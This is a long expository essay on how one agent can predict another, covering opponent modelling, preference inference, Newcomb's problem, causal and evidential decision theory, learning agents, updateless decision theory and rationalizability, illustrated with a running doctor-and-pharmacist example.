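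In adversarial risk analysis, which grew out of Kadane and Larkey's proposal, the analyst works through the opponent's problem from the opponent's side. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes how she puts probabilities on whatever she doesn't know about the opponent's goals, beliefs and resources, and from these works out a probability for each thing the opponent might do. For example, Alice might know that Bob expects 90 from L after a positive test but be unsure how highly he values a partial cure. If she thinks that any value from 75 to 95 is equally likely, she should put 75% on his ordering L, since he will order it whenever the value is below 90. Alice uses the assumption that Bob maximises expected utility only to forecast what he will do, and she can drop it if his orders don't fit it.

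Alice could also assume less. *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games* (2017) uses the assumption that an opponent maximises expected utility mainly to establish what the opponent's decisions might depend on, and past data can supply the numbers. If Bob is rational, he won't choose a drug by the patient's room number unless the room has a bearing on the outcome. If it has none, Alice can leave room numbers out of her model and learn the rest by watching him.

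### How learned models make predictions

Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, survey how computer programs model other agents. They define a model as a function that takes some of an interaction's history as input and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next act or current goal. The simplest kind counts past acts, as in fictitious play (1951), where each player assumes that the other will choose each act with the same frequency as in the past.

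Counting ignores the situation, so a better model would fit a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. The rule could be a decision tree or a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states in response to what it observes. Even an automaton can be hard to learn, because finding one that fits an agent's behaviour is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

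Another approach starts with a few guesses about what the agent might be like, which Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2016) call types in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. Each type is a program that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible act. Experts can write the types, or a computer can generate them from past data. The observer updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule and then plans against the likely ones.

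Suppose the pharmacy can see Bob's test results, and Alice considers three types. The first orders whichever drug the test supports, the second orders L or R only after two matching results, and the third nearly always orders L. All three occasionally do something else. Alice then sees Bob order L for one patient after a positive test and for another after a negative test.

| Type | Chance of L after a positive | Chance of L after a negative | At the start | After the first order | After the second order |
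|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the test | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.652 | 0.12 |
| Wants two tests | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Favours L | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.261 | 0.864 |

Multiplying each type's starting probability by the probabilities of the two orders under that type gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0225, 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.003 and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.1875, gives the new probabilities in the last column. Alice's forecast that Bob will order L after a negative test rises from 22% to 78%. She can make this forecast without knowing why he might favour L, because none of the types includes any beliefs or aims.

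A third approach is for Alice to model Bob as someone who is modelling her. Larrouy and Lecouteux favour a version based on simulation theory, a theory from psychology which holds that people predict others by imagining themselves in their place. In the Stag Hunt, Alice might imagine being Bob and believing that Alice is likely to hunt the stag. If she were Bob, she would then hunt the stag, so she expects him to do so. This works if he reasons as she does. But if he always picks the option with the best worst case, he will hunt the hare, since that guarantees him a payoff of at least 1. Larrouy and Lecouteux note that in experiments people's predictions lean too far towards what they themselves would do.

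### Where the predictions fail

A type can become very probable just because the others fit the record worse. Suppose two doctors order under Bob's name, each handling a random half of the patients, and one follows the test while the other favours L. If Alice assumes that a single type is behind all the orders and keeps multiplying, she will become almost certain that Bob favours L, because that type fits the mixed record less badly than the other two. She will then forecast L at 90% after a negative test, when the actual rate is 47.5%. Albrecht and colleagues analyse when multiplying leads to correct beliefs, and study other formulas for agents whose type changes at random during the interaction.

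They also developed a statistical test that an observer can run during the interaction to check whether a type is correct. In Alice's case, even a simple tally of orders after negative tests would show the mistake. In their experiments, the observer's initial probabilities could have a lasting effect on its payoffs, and the size of the effect depended on how far ahead the observer planned.

Conduct is harder to predict in new situations, because there is no record to check. Suppose the hospital starts to stock the fourth drug, the one worth 95 for certain. Bob has never ordered it, so Alice can't predict from his past orders whether he will. If she knew that he wanted a cure and chose well, she would expect him to switch to it at once. Albrecht and colleagues list as an advantage of types that each one covers situations that haven't come up yet. But the forecast for those situations depends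 on whatever the type's author put into it.

A change of incentives causes a similar problem. Bob may favour L because he trusts it, or because the manufacturer pays him a bonus. The two explanations fit his record equally well but lead to different forecasts once the bonus stops. Albrecht and Stone warn that a model's predictions can be very unreliable when the observer doesn't know which factors an agent's decisions depend on and can't reconstruct them from the history.

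A forecast of an agent that learns can fail because the agent has learned to predict the forecaster. Suppose Alice, a goalkeeper, dives to whichever side Bob has shot at more often. He has shot left six times and right four times, so she dives left. If he has worked out her rule, he shoots right and scores. The count is now six to five, so she dives left again and he scores again. Early modelling methods mostly assumed that the other agent's behaviour was fixed, but Albrecht and Stone report that more methods now allow for some change. Under certain conditions, players who keep learning about each other do come to predict each other well.

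### The same conduct from opposite aims

More data would help with most of these problems, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that no amount of data on what Bob does can settle what he wants. The paper supposes that an observer already knows a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function, which gives the value of each act in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

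They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that policy regardless. That may sound like a cheat, but there are less artificial cases. Here is one with two Bobs:

1. The first Bob values a full cure at 100, a partial cure at 80 and no cure at 0, and gives the drug with the highest expected value.
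2. The second Bob values them at −100, −80 and 0, and gives the drug with the lowest expected value.
3. If both have credence q in the gene, then L, the safe drug and R are worth 100q, 80 and 100(1 − q) to the first Bob and −100q, −80 and −100(1 − q) to the second, so they always give the same drug.

The second Bob wants his patients to stay ill, and he is so bad at getting what he wants that he treats them as well as the first Bob does.

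Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the second Bob is the program for the first with two changes of sign, so it is hardly any longer, although most people would dismiss the second Bob as needlessly complicated. In general, reversing both the aims and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity that predicts exactly the same behaviour.

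Two other explanations are always close to the simplest possible: that Bob wants nothing and acts from habit, or that he values doing whatever he does. This is because any correct explanation must contain enough information to produce his policy, and each of these adds only a few lines of code to that. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the intended explanation was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time, or limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, and found that the problem remained.

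They conjecture that for real people the intended explanation is longer than these rivals. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their argument is informal and doesn't apply to someone as orderly as the first Bob, whose aims and method can be stated in one sentence. The tie between him and the second Bob doesn't depend on that argument.

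The table shows what follows for Alice when Bob has a positive result from the good test, and she knows that it is false.

| Explanation of Bob | Prediction | Best by his aims | Rational for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a cure, picks the highest value | L | R | L |
| Wants no cure, picks the lowest value | L | L | R |
| Wants nothing, acts from habit | L | All equal | All equal |
| Wants to do whatever he does | L | L | L |

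The predictions are the same in every row, but no two rows agree on both claims. So if Alice knows only how Bob behaves, she can predict him but has no grounds for accepting either a best-action claim or a rationality claim. This supports the third position better than the pharmacy example did, because here she can't establish the two claims, while there she just had no use for them. She can still use his choice as evidence about the patient, because in every row he gives L only after a positive test.

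She would have trouble if she had to act on Bob's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. For any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the greatest that any policy could have. A helper who can't rule out any reward function therefore can't rule out doing great harm by Bob's own standards.

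### What else Alice can go on

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the whole policy, but Alice has seen only some of what Bob does and has to extrapolate. Harsanyi's defenders can say she needs to assume rationality for that, and the fourth drug suggests they are partly right. If she thinks Bob acts from habit, she has no reason to expect him to change, but if she thinks he wants a cure and chooses well, she will expect him to switch. The second Bob would switch too, though, since −95 is the lowest value on offer. So to predict the switch, Alice has to assume that Bob makes all his choices from one set of values and by one rule, but not that he is good at getting what he wants.

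Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, one works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. People who play against a chess computer can't follow its circuits and may know nothing about its program, but they can often predict its replies by looking for good moves.

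Dennett thought having beliefs and desires amounts to being reliably predictable in this way, so he too judged such descriptions by how well they predict. But he thought the player would have no practical way to predict the computer without assuming that it was rational. His method also rules out the second Bob, because it starts from the desires a doctor ought to have. Alice brings that assumption about doctors to the data, and she couldn't have got it from Bob's prescriptions alone.

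A more obvious way to find out what Bob wants is to ask him. If he says that he wants his patients to recover, that seems to be strong evidence against the second Bob, provided Alice assumes that Bob is mostly sincere and knows his own mind. She has to assume this because talking is also behaviour, and a Bob who always picked the worst means to his ends might well announce the opposite of what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons for caution about whether people know their own minds. People's reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions, and in one experiment some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. But those findings are about details, and they give Alice no reason to doubt a doctor who says that he would rather cure people than not.

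She might also look at how Bob reaches his decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house and has to call or fold. Her opponent can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. The player calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two aims are opposites on this hand. If the player were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimated its chance of winning from the cards or from the opponent's manner, and whether it called when that chance was high or low.

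Even then, the observer has to assume that a variable named after the chance of winning stands for that chance. The same caution applies to Alice's model of Bob. It may have separate parts for his beliefs and his aims, but if she fitted it only to his behaviour, her labels for those parts are guesses.

Armstrong and Mindermann allow that people can know what others want. People often agree about each other's aims, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A few such assumptions might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. One approach that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising starts by assuming that a person is roughly rational, then adjusts the planner to fit the person's systematic mistakes. With a human doctor, Alice can rely on the assumptions people ordinarily make about each other. If Bob were a program built by strangers, she would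 have less reason to think those assumptions applied.

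## When being predicted changes which act is best

In the drug example, the patient either has the gene or lacks it, regardless of what anyone expects Bob to do. So one drug is already best, even if nobody knows which. But if someone has predicted Bob's choice and acted on the prediction, which act is best may depend on what Bob was going to do, including what he would do if told which act is best. In that case, Alice can't always work out his best act without considering how he would respond to hearing it.

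### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Bob faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. He can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected him to take only that box, and has left the box empty if it expected him to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and Bob knows all this.

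Evidential decision theory tells Bob to weight each outcome by its probability given that he does the act. If s is a possible state of the world (here, the opaque box being full or empty), then

EU_evidential(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so taking only that box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Bob should take one box, even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time.

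Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. Bob's choice can't alter what is already in the box, so for both acts he should use the same probability p that it is full. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

The calculation for the three drugs used the evidential definition of expected utility. The causal definition would have given the same figures, because once Bob knows his test result, his choice of drug gives him no further evidence about the gene.

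A copy of the agent can play the same role as a predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while if only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Whatever the other does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Now suppose Bob is a computer program playing against a copy of himself that has the same input. Under causal decision theory, Bob should still defect. But if the copy makes the same choice as Bob with probability r, then under evidential decision theory the expected payoff is r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1 for cooperating and 2(1 − r) for defecting. Cooperating is better if r is above 0.75, and if the copy always matches him, Bob gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

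### The theory inside a rationality claim

Suppose Alice has two models of Bob, with the same beliefs and desire for money, that fit every prescription he has written. One calculates expected utility evidentially and the other causally. When Bob comes to the two boxes, the first model implies that taking one box is rational for him, and the second implies that taking both is. The models make the same assumptions about the predictor, the boxes and Bob's beliefs about them, so Alice can't choose between the claims by checking the facts. To accept either claim, she also has to accept a decision theory.

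A causal theorist can avoid this if she only wants to predict what Bob will do. If she knows that he reasons evidentially, she should expect him to take one box, and can think that he is needlessly giving up $1,000. But she can't tell from his prescriptions which way he reasons, so she needs to have seen him in a case where the theories differ.

Such cases may be less common than they look. According to the "tickle" defence of evidential decision theory, sophisticated agents can examine their own beliefs and desires before they act. If Bob already knows what inclines him to take one box, and the predictor relied on the same inclination, his choice gives him no further evidence about what the box contains, so he should take both. Critics have argued against this defence using models of how people deliberate. Simon Huttegger argues that, when deliberation is adequately understood, the defence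 works in more cases than philosophers had thought, though not in all.

Best-action claims are also strange here. Suppose Alice can see into the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, she can truthfully tell Bob that he would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, but Bob already knows this. The doctor who gave the safe drug knew that it wasn't the best one but couldn't tell which of the others was. Bob, however, knows that taking both boxes is best in this sense, and doing so is still irrational according to evidential decision theory.

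If Bob makes a habit of following Alice's advice, and the predictor can foresee that he will, he can expect $11,000. If he ignores her and takes one box, he can expect $990,000. So Bob can lose a lot of money by habitually acting on best-action claims, even when they are all true.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

Defenders of taking one box point out that about 99 of every hundred people who do so leave with a million dollars, compared with about one of every hundred who take both. They argue that if taking both were rational, the people who do it would not end up so much poorer.

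*On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay on a theory proposed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a version in which both boxes are transparent. Here evidential decision theory also recommends taking both, because Bob can see whether the million is there and his choice gives him no further evidence about it. But almost everyone who takes just one box still leaves with a million, and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent, so they count taking one box as rational in both versions. In their theory, an agent chooses as though it were determining its decision procedure's output wherever that procedure runs, including inside the predictor.

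Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, reaches a similar conclusion about anyone whom others can reliably predict. He discusses Parfit's case of a motorist stranded in a desert. A passing driver will take the motorist home for a reward, which he can pay only once he gets there. By then he will have nothing to gain by paying, so a driver who can predict that he won't pay leaves him in the desert. Greene argues that cases like this have the same structure as Newcomb's problem with the million-dollar box already open. He proposes that agents should carry out the plan that would have maximised expected value at the beginning, rather than the act that maximises it at the moment of choice. He also claims that this account has an empirical advantage, because it predicts that rational agents will tend to do better than others with equally accurate beliefs.

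The causal theorist replies that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. People who take both boxes are poorer because they mostly faced an empty box, not because they chose badly from what was in front of them. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 when the box is full, and $1,000 rather than nothing when it is empty. Causal decision theory can also explain why Bob might want to become someone who takes one box. Before the predictor makes its prediction, he should pay up to $979,000 for a drug that would change him, since taking it then would cause the predictor to fill the box, whereas taking it once the boxes are in front of him would not.

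Both comparisons are correct. The argument from success compares ways of choosing, while the reply compares the acts open to Bob now, much like the earlier distinction between a procedure and a criterion. Both positions have awkward consequences. The causal theorist has to advise people to make themselves irrational if they can do it in time, and Greene has to tell someone who can see a million dollars that it is rational not to take another $1,000. If Alice is designing an agent that others will be able to predict, the argument from success seems more relevant. If she meets Bob after the predictor has gone, and the predictor could not have foreseen her advice, it is hard to see what he would lose by taking both.

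### Claims that belief makes false or true

In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist's answer stays the same whatever Bob decides, but in other cases it changes as soon as he accepts it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described one such case in 1976, and *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a version with numbers. Death has predicted which city Bob will be in tomorrow and will come for him there. Bob can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If Alice tells Bob that Aleppo is his best choice, and he believes her and goes, then Death has predicted this and is waiting there, so Damascus would have been better. If she tells him that Damascus is best and he stays, her claim becomes false in the same way.

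Bob can do better by tossing a coin, if Death can predict the toss but not its result. Each city is then worth 5 to Bob, so the claim that both cities are equally good can still be true once he believes it.

If Bob can't randomise independently of a seller's simulation of him, the seller can exploit him. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses a variant of an offer devised by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. Bob can buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has simulated him and put $3 in each box that the simulated Bob didn't buy. Whatever Bob thinks the simulated Bob did, he must give at least one box an even chance or better of containing $3, so that box is worth at least $1.50 to him. Causal decision theory therefore tells him to buy it. If the simulation always matches him, the box he buys is always empty and he loses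 $1 each time, though he could have bought neither. If he and the simulated Bob could each toss a separate coin, he would gain 50 cents on average by buying a box at random.

Other claims become true when people believe them. Bell and colleagues describe a game in which Bob and another player each choose a or b. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. The other player follows the same policy as Bob. If Bob believes that b is best and always plays it, then b is best for him, because the other player is playing it too. But he would have got twice as much if he had believed that a is best.

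A forecaster can trap a whole group like this. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies people who must decide whether to contribute to preventing a disaster. For example, suppose three people each have 100 and can pay 10 to help. Unless at least two of them help, each faces a 50% chance of losing the 100. Helping is worthwhile only if exactly one other person will help. Alice publishes a forecast of what each will do, and everyone trusts it and responds to it.

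- If she forecasts that nobody will help, nobody does. The forecast is correct, and each person can expect 50.
- If she forecasts that two particular people will help, they do and the third doesn't. This forecast is also correct, and the three get 90, 90 and 100.
- If she forecasts that all three will help, each decides that the others can manage, and nobody helps.

Now suppose Alice cares only about accuracy, and after each round forecasts whatever people did last time. A group of ten that needs five helpers will settle on a good outcome only if her first forecast names exactly five. If she tosses a coin for each person, this happens about a quarter of the time, or about 8% of the time in a group of a hundred that needs fifty. Otherwise she ends up correctly forecasting that nobody will help. Góis and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for groups in which everyone affects everyone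 else. They also show that a forecaster who knows how people respond can steer them to better outcomes by giving up some accuracy, but only up to a point, because in their model people stop trusting forecasts that turn out wrong.

If Bob can see Alice's forecasts, two of them may be equally accurate but have very different results. Alice then has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy. This is a problem for the view that she should only predict Bob and should judge her model by its predictions.

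### Ratifiability

Some philosophers hold that a rational choice must be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows they have chosen it. Bell and colleagues define ratifiability for policies, which may mix several acts with fixed probabilities. A policy is ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, every act it sometimes selects has the highest expected value available. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the probability that Bob will take one box. Always taking one box earns him 10 and always taking both earns him 5, but under any fixed policy, taking both earns 5 more than taking one.

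| Problem | Ratifiable policies, with their value | Policy with the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always take both (5) | Always take one (10) |
| Death in Damascus | Toss a fair coin (5) | Toss a fair coin (5) |
| Coordination game | Always a (2), always b (1), or a one time in three (0.67) | Always a (2) |

If Alice recommends a ratifiable policy to Bob, he won't have a reason to abandon it once he accepts her advice. But it may not be the most profitable policy or the only ratifiable one. Philosophers still dispute whether rationality requires ratifiability.

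### What learning agents converge to

Bell and colleagues studied how computer programs that learn by trial and error would act in such cases. Their programs use value-based reinforcement learning, which means they estimate the reward from each act, update the estimates with experience, and increasingly favour the acts with the highest estimates. They prove that if such a program keeps trying all its options, its estimates are accurate in the long run, and it settles on a policy, then that policy must be ratifiable. If the policy included an act that was inferior given that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the program would move away from the policy.

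In Newcomb's problem, this leads it to the worse policy. Suppose the program takes one box 80% of the time. It earns 8 on average when it takes one box and 13 when it takes both, so it starts taking both more often. As the predictor adjusts, these averages fall, reaching 2 and 7 when the program takes one box only 20% of the time. Taking both still earns 5 more on average, so the program ends up taking both every time. It then earns 5, down from an average of 9 at the start.

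Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards vary continuously with the policy. But the program may never settle on it. In Death in Damascus, a program that nearly always picks whichever act has the higher estimate can't settle, because the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. In a version where going to Aleppo is worth 5 even if Death is there, the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three. Programs whose choices shift more gradually as their estimates change reliably reached that policy in experiments, if their randomness faded slowly enough. The same programs kept changing their behaviour in a form of rock-paper-scissors where losing takes away ten times as many points as winning adds and the opponent has the same policy. Bell and colleagues conjecture that they would never settle.

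Their practical example is self-driving cars. Suppose that in a trial, a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers can't tell which day is which. The results will probably favour careful driving, since it prevents accidents and takes little extra time. If the manufacturer then makes all its cars careful, people will learn that the cars give way, and will start cutting in front of them. Drivers have reportedly bullied cautious cars in this way. The trial correctly measured the value of each way of driving while other drivers' expectations stayed fixed, but it couldn't measure the value of being known to drive that way.

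Alternatively, the program can estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. Earlier work showed that such learners tend towards the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present a small program that compares policies by their worst cases. It considers a set of hypotheses about its environment, without assigning relative probabilities to some of them, and picks the policy whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. They report that it finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. They describe the program as a proof of concept, and it handles only simple decisions in which the situation doesn't change from one choice to the next.

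Another experiment from 2026 suggests that training can also change what a program claims is rational. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports on Kimi K2.6, a language model trained further on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, with the payoffs given above. The model answered each problem 16 times, and the experimenters graded each answer by the points it would earn on average against the other 15. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and earns about 0.47, while a defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and earns 1.6. The average grade is 0.75. Training made answers with above-average grades more likely, so it favoured defection, even though every answer would have earned 1 if all had cooperated and 0 if all had defected.

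After 70 rounds of this, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory when asked which decision theory is correct. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and 2 moved the other way. The effect depended on wording. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, the model answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. It never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong, where most users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma.

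The experimenters chose a simple set-up so that any effect would be easy to detect, and they don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training. But the model had learned no new facts about copies or payoffs that would justify the change. If Bob were a model like this, Alice would have little reason to treat his judgments about what is rational as independent evidence for causal decision theory.

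### When Bob can predict the predictor

In all of these cases, the predictor knew more about Bob than Bob knew about the predictor. A problem called Agent Simulates Predictor reverses this. Bob has enough computing power to work out exactly what the predictor will do, while the predictor can only reason about Bob in general terms. He simulates it, learns whether the opaque box is full, and takes both boxes either way. The predictor can foresee this without simulating him in detail, so it leaves the opaque box empty and Bob gets $1,000. If he had been unable to run the simulation, he might have taken only the opaque box and got a million.

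*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on a forum for AI alignment research, gives two formal versions. They use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, a stronger set of axioms that can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. Bob looks for a proof that one of his acts would get him $1,001,000, then that one would get him $1,000,000, and so on down. He does the first act for which he finds a proof.

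In the first version, Bob searches for proofs in ZFC up to some long but finite length, and the predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic without limit.

1. Bob's search must end, so Peano arithmetic can prove what he does by tracing it step by step.
2. ZFC can prove this, and can also prove that Peano arithmetic makes no mistakes. Bob can therefore prove that the predictor will expect him to take one box exactly if he takes one box.
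3. It follows that taking one box gets him $1,000,000. He can't prove that any act gets him more, so he takes one box, and the predictor has filled it.

In the second version, Bob and the predictor swap methods. The predictor's search now has a limit, so Bob can trace it and prove whether the box is full. He then proves that taking both boxes gets him $1,001,000 if it is full, or $1,000 if it is empty, and takes both in either case. The predictor can prove in ZFC that he will take both, so it leaves the box empty. A reader points out that Bob's axioms can't prove that the predictor's are consistent, which might make it right for him to take both. The post still presents this version as a failure.

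A possible solution is for Bob to commit before he knows too much. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, suggests that he think briefly, use his beliefs at that point to choose a policy for handling whatever he works out later, and only then think at length. When he chooses the policy, he doesn't know what the predictor will do, but he knows that it can follow his reasoning so far. A policy of taking one box therefore looks best, and he keeps to it after running the simulation. This is close to updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything.

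Demski calls his method a dirty trick because it doesn't say how long Bob should think before choosing. If Bob stops too soon, he may choose a foolish policy out of ignorance, but if he thinks for too long, he will already know what is in the box. In a comment on the post, Martín Soto argues that no general rule could remove this trade-off, because Bob could know which information to avoid only if he had already considered it or had been lucky in his starting beliefs. Soto therefore thinks researchers should look at what works in realistic situations instead of trying to prove a general solution.

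### Chicken

An agent can lose by responding well to predictions even when there is no predictor filling boxes. In the game of Chicken, Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alice goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If q is the probability that Bob goes straight, swerving is worth 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q to Alice and going straight is worth 4(1 − q), so she should swerve if q is above one half. Suppose she has an accurate model of Bob and always picks the best response to its prediction. If Bob knows this, he can commit himself to going straight, perhaps by visibly throwing his steering wheel out of the window. Alice predicts that he will go straight, swerves and gets 1, while he gets 4. Her prediction is correct, and swerving is her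 best act given what he will do, but he made the commitment only because he expected her to respond that way. Drivers who cut in front of cautious cars exploit the same habit.

When Alice ran the hospital pharmacy, she could treat Bob's orders as given because they didn't depend on how she made her plans. In Chicken, Bob's choice does depend on how she responds to predictions, so she may do better with a policy that isn't always a best response. Suppose she swerves if she predicts that Bob will swerve, but goes straight 30% of the time if she predicts that he will go straight. If Bob understands this, he expects 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from going straight and 3 from swerving. He therefore swerves, and Alice gets 3 instead of the 1 she would get by always best-responding.

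Against drivers who would go straight no matter what she did, she does worse with the policy, getting 0.7 on average instead of the 1 she would get by always swerving. Suppose all the other drivers would exploit someone who always swerved, but would swerve themselves if they understood her policy. Then the policy benefits her overall if these drivers make up more than about 13% of those she meets.

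Agents that follow updateless decision theory can choose a policy of this kind, or can do the bullying themselves. Demski, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, grants that they have the upper hand over agents that just respond to what they learn. But when two updateless agents meet, each wants to settle its policy first, so that the other has to adapt. Each would also like to know how the other will react, but it can't find out without delaying. Demski describes this as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". If both commit to going straight, both get 0.

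One reader of Demski's post suggested that the updateless agent could resist bullies by swerving for a madman who was always going to go straight, but crashing into a clever opponent who had turned himself into a madman to exploit it. A clever opponent who foresaw the crash would never try. Another reader asked what a human should do against the program that the first reader had written down, if it could simulate the human perfectly. He answered that the human should go straight, because the program would predict this and swerve. The first reader accepted that this would happen. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the program's greater power to predict its opponent would leave it worse off.

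Another participant argued that no player of such games can do best against everyone, because the best strategy depends on who else is playing. If Alice and another player disagree about what outcome is fair, and each punishes the other for unfairness, they may crash even though neither is a bully. Both may also have chosen their policies before learning anything that would have let them avoid the crash.

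Demski thinks it still makes sense to be updateless about ordinary facts, but he doubts that two agents can coordinate by each choosing a policy in ignorance of the other. Game theorists mostly explain how players reach an equilibrium by supposing that the players learn what to expect from repeated play, real or imagined. Demski suspects that updateless agents would also need to learn about each other in a similar way.

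## Agents that learn to predict each other

Repeated play can teach Alice what to expect from Bob, but Bob is learning about her at the same time, and it isn't obvious that both can succeed. In the game of matching pennies, each shows one side of a coin. If the sides match, Alice wins 1 from Bob, and if they differ, he wins 1 from her. Suppose neither acts at random, and each correctly predicts the other and plays the best response. If Bob shows heads, Alice predicts it and shows heads too, but Bob predicts that, so he should have shown tails. If he shows tails, Alice shows tails, and he should have shown heads. So at least one of them must predict wrongly, fail to play the best response or act at random.

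In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find the same game in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley expects him to think. If Alice and Bob were programs, and each predicted the other by running it, Alice would simulate Bob simulating Alice, and neither would ever finish, however much computing power they had.

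If both toss fair coins, the problem goes away. Each correctly predicts even odds, and since heads and tails are then both worth 0, tossing a coin is a best response. But showing heads every time is also a best response, so Bob can't infer that Alice will toss a coin just from knowing that she is rational.

### What rationality alone rules out

In other games, Alice can work out a good deal from claims about what is rational for Bob, provided she also thinks that he reasons about her in the same way. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently showed in 1984 how much she can work out. For two players, the method deletes every act that isn't a best response to any forecast of what the other player might do. Some of the remaining acts may have been best responses only to forecasts that included deleted acts, so these are deleted too, and the process repeats until no more acts can be deleted.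 The remaining acts are called rationalizable.

Here is a small version of Kaushik Basu's traveller's dilemma. An airline has lost two identical suitcases, and Alice and Bob each claim 2, 3 or 4 for theirs. The airline pays each of them the lower claim, with a bonus of 2 for whoever claimed less and a penalty of 2 for whoever claimed more. The table gives Alice's payoffs, and Bob's are the mirror image.

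| | Bob claims 2 | Bob claims 3 | Bob claims 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice claims 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Alice claims 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Alice claims 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

1. If there is any chance that Bob will claim 3 or 4, Alice does better by claiming 3 than by claiming 4. If there is none, she does better by claiming 2. So a rational player never claims 4.
2. With 4 gone, claiming 2 is better than claiming 3 whatever the other player does.

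Only 2 is rationalizable, although both would have got 4 if they had both claimed it. Each deletion also requires another layer of belief. Alice can rule out a claim of 4 from Bob just by accepting that he is rational, but to predict that he will claim 2, she also has to accept that he thinks she is rational. This may be too much to assume. In experiments with a wider range of claims and a small bonus, people mostly claim far more than the minimum, so Alice would do better to predict from people's past claims.

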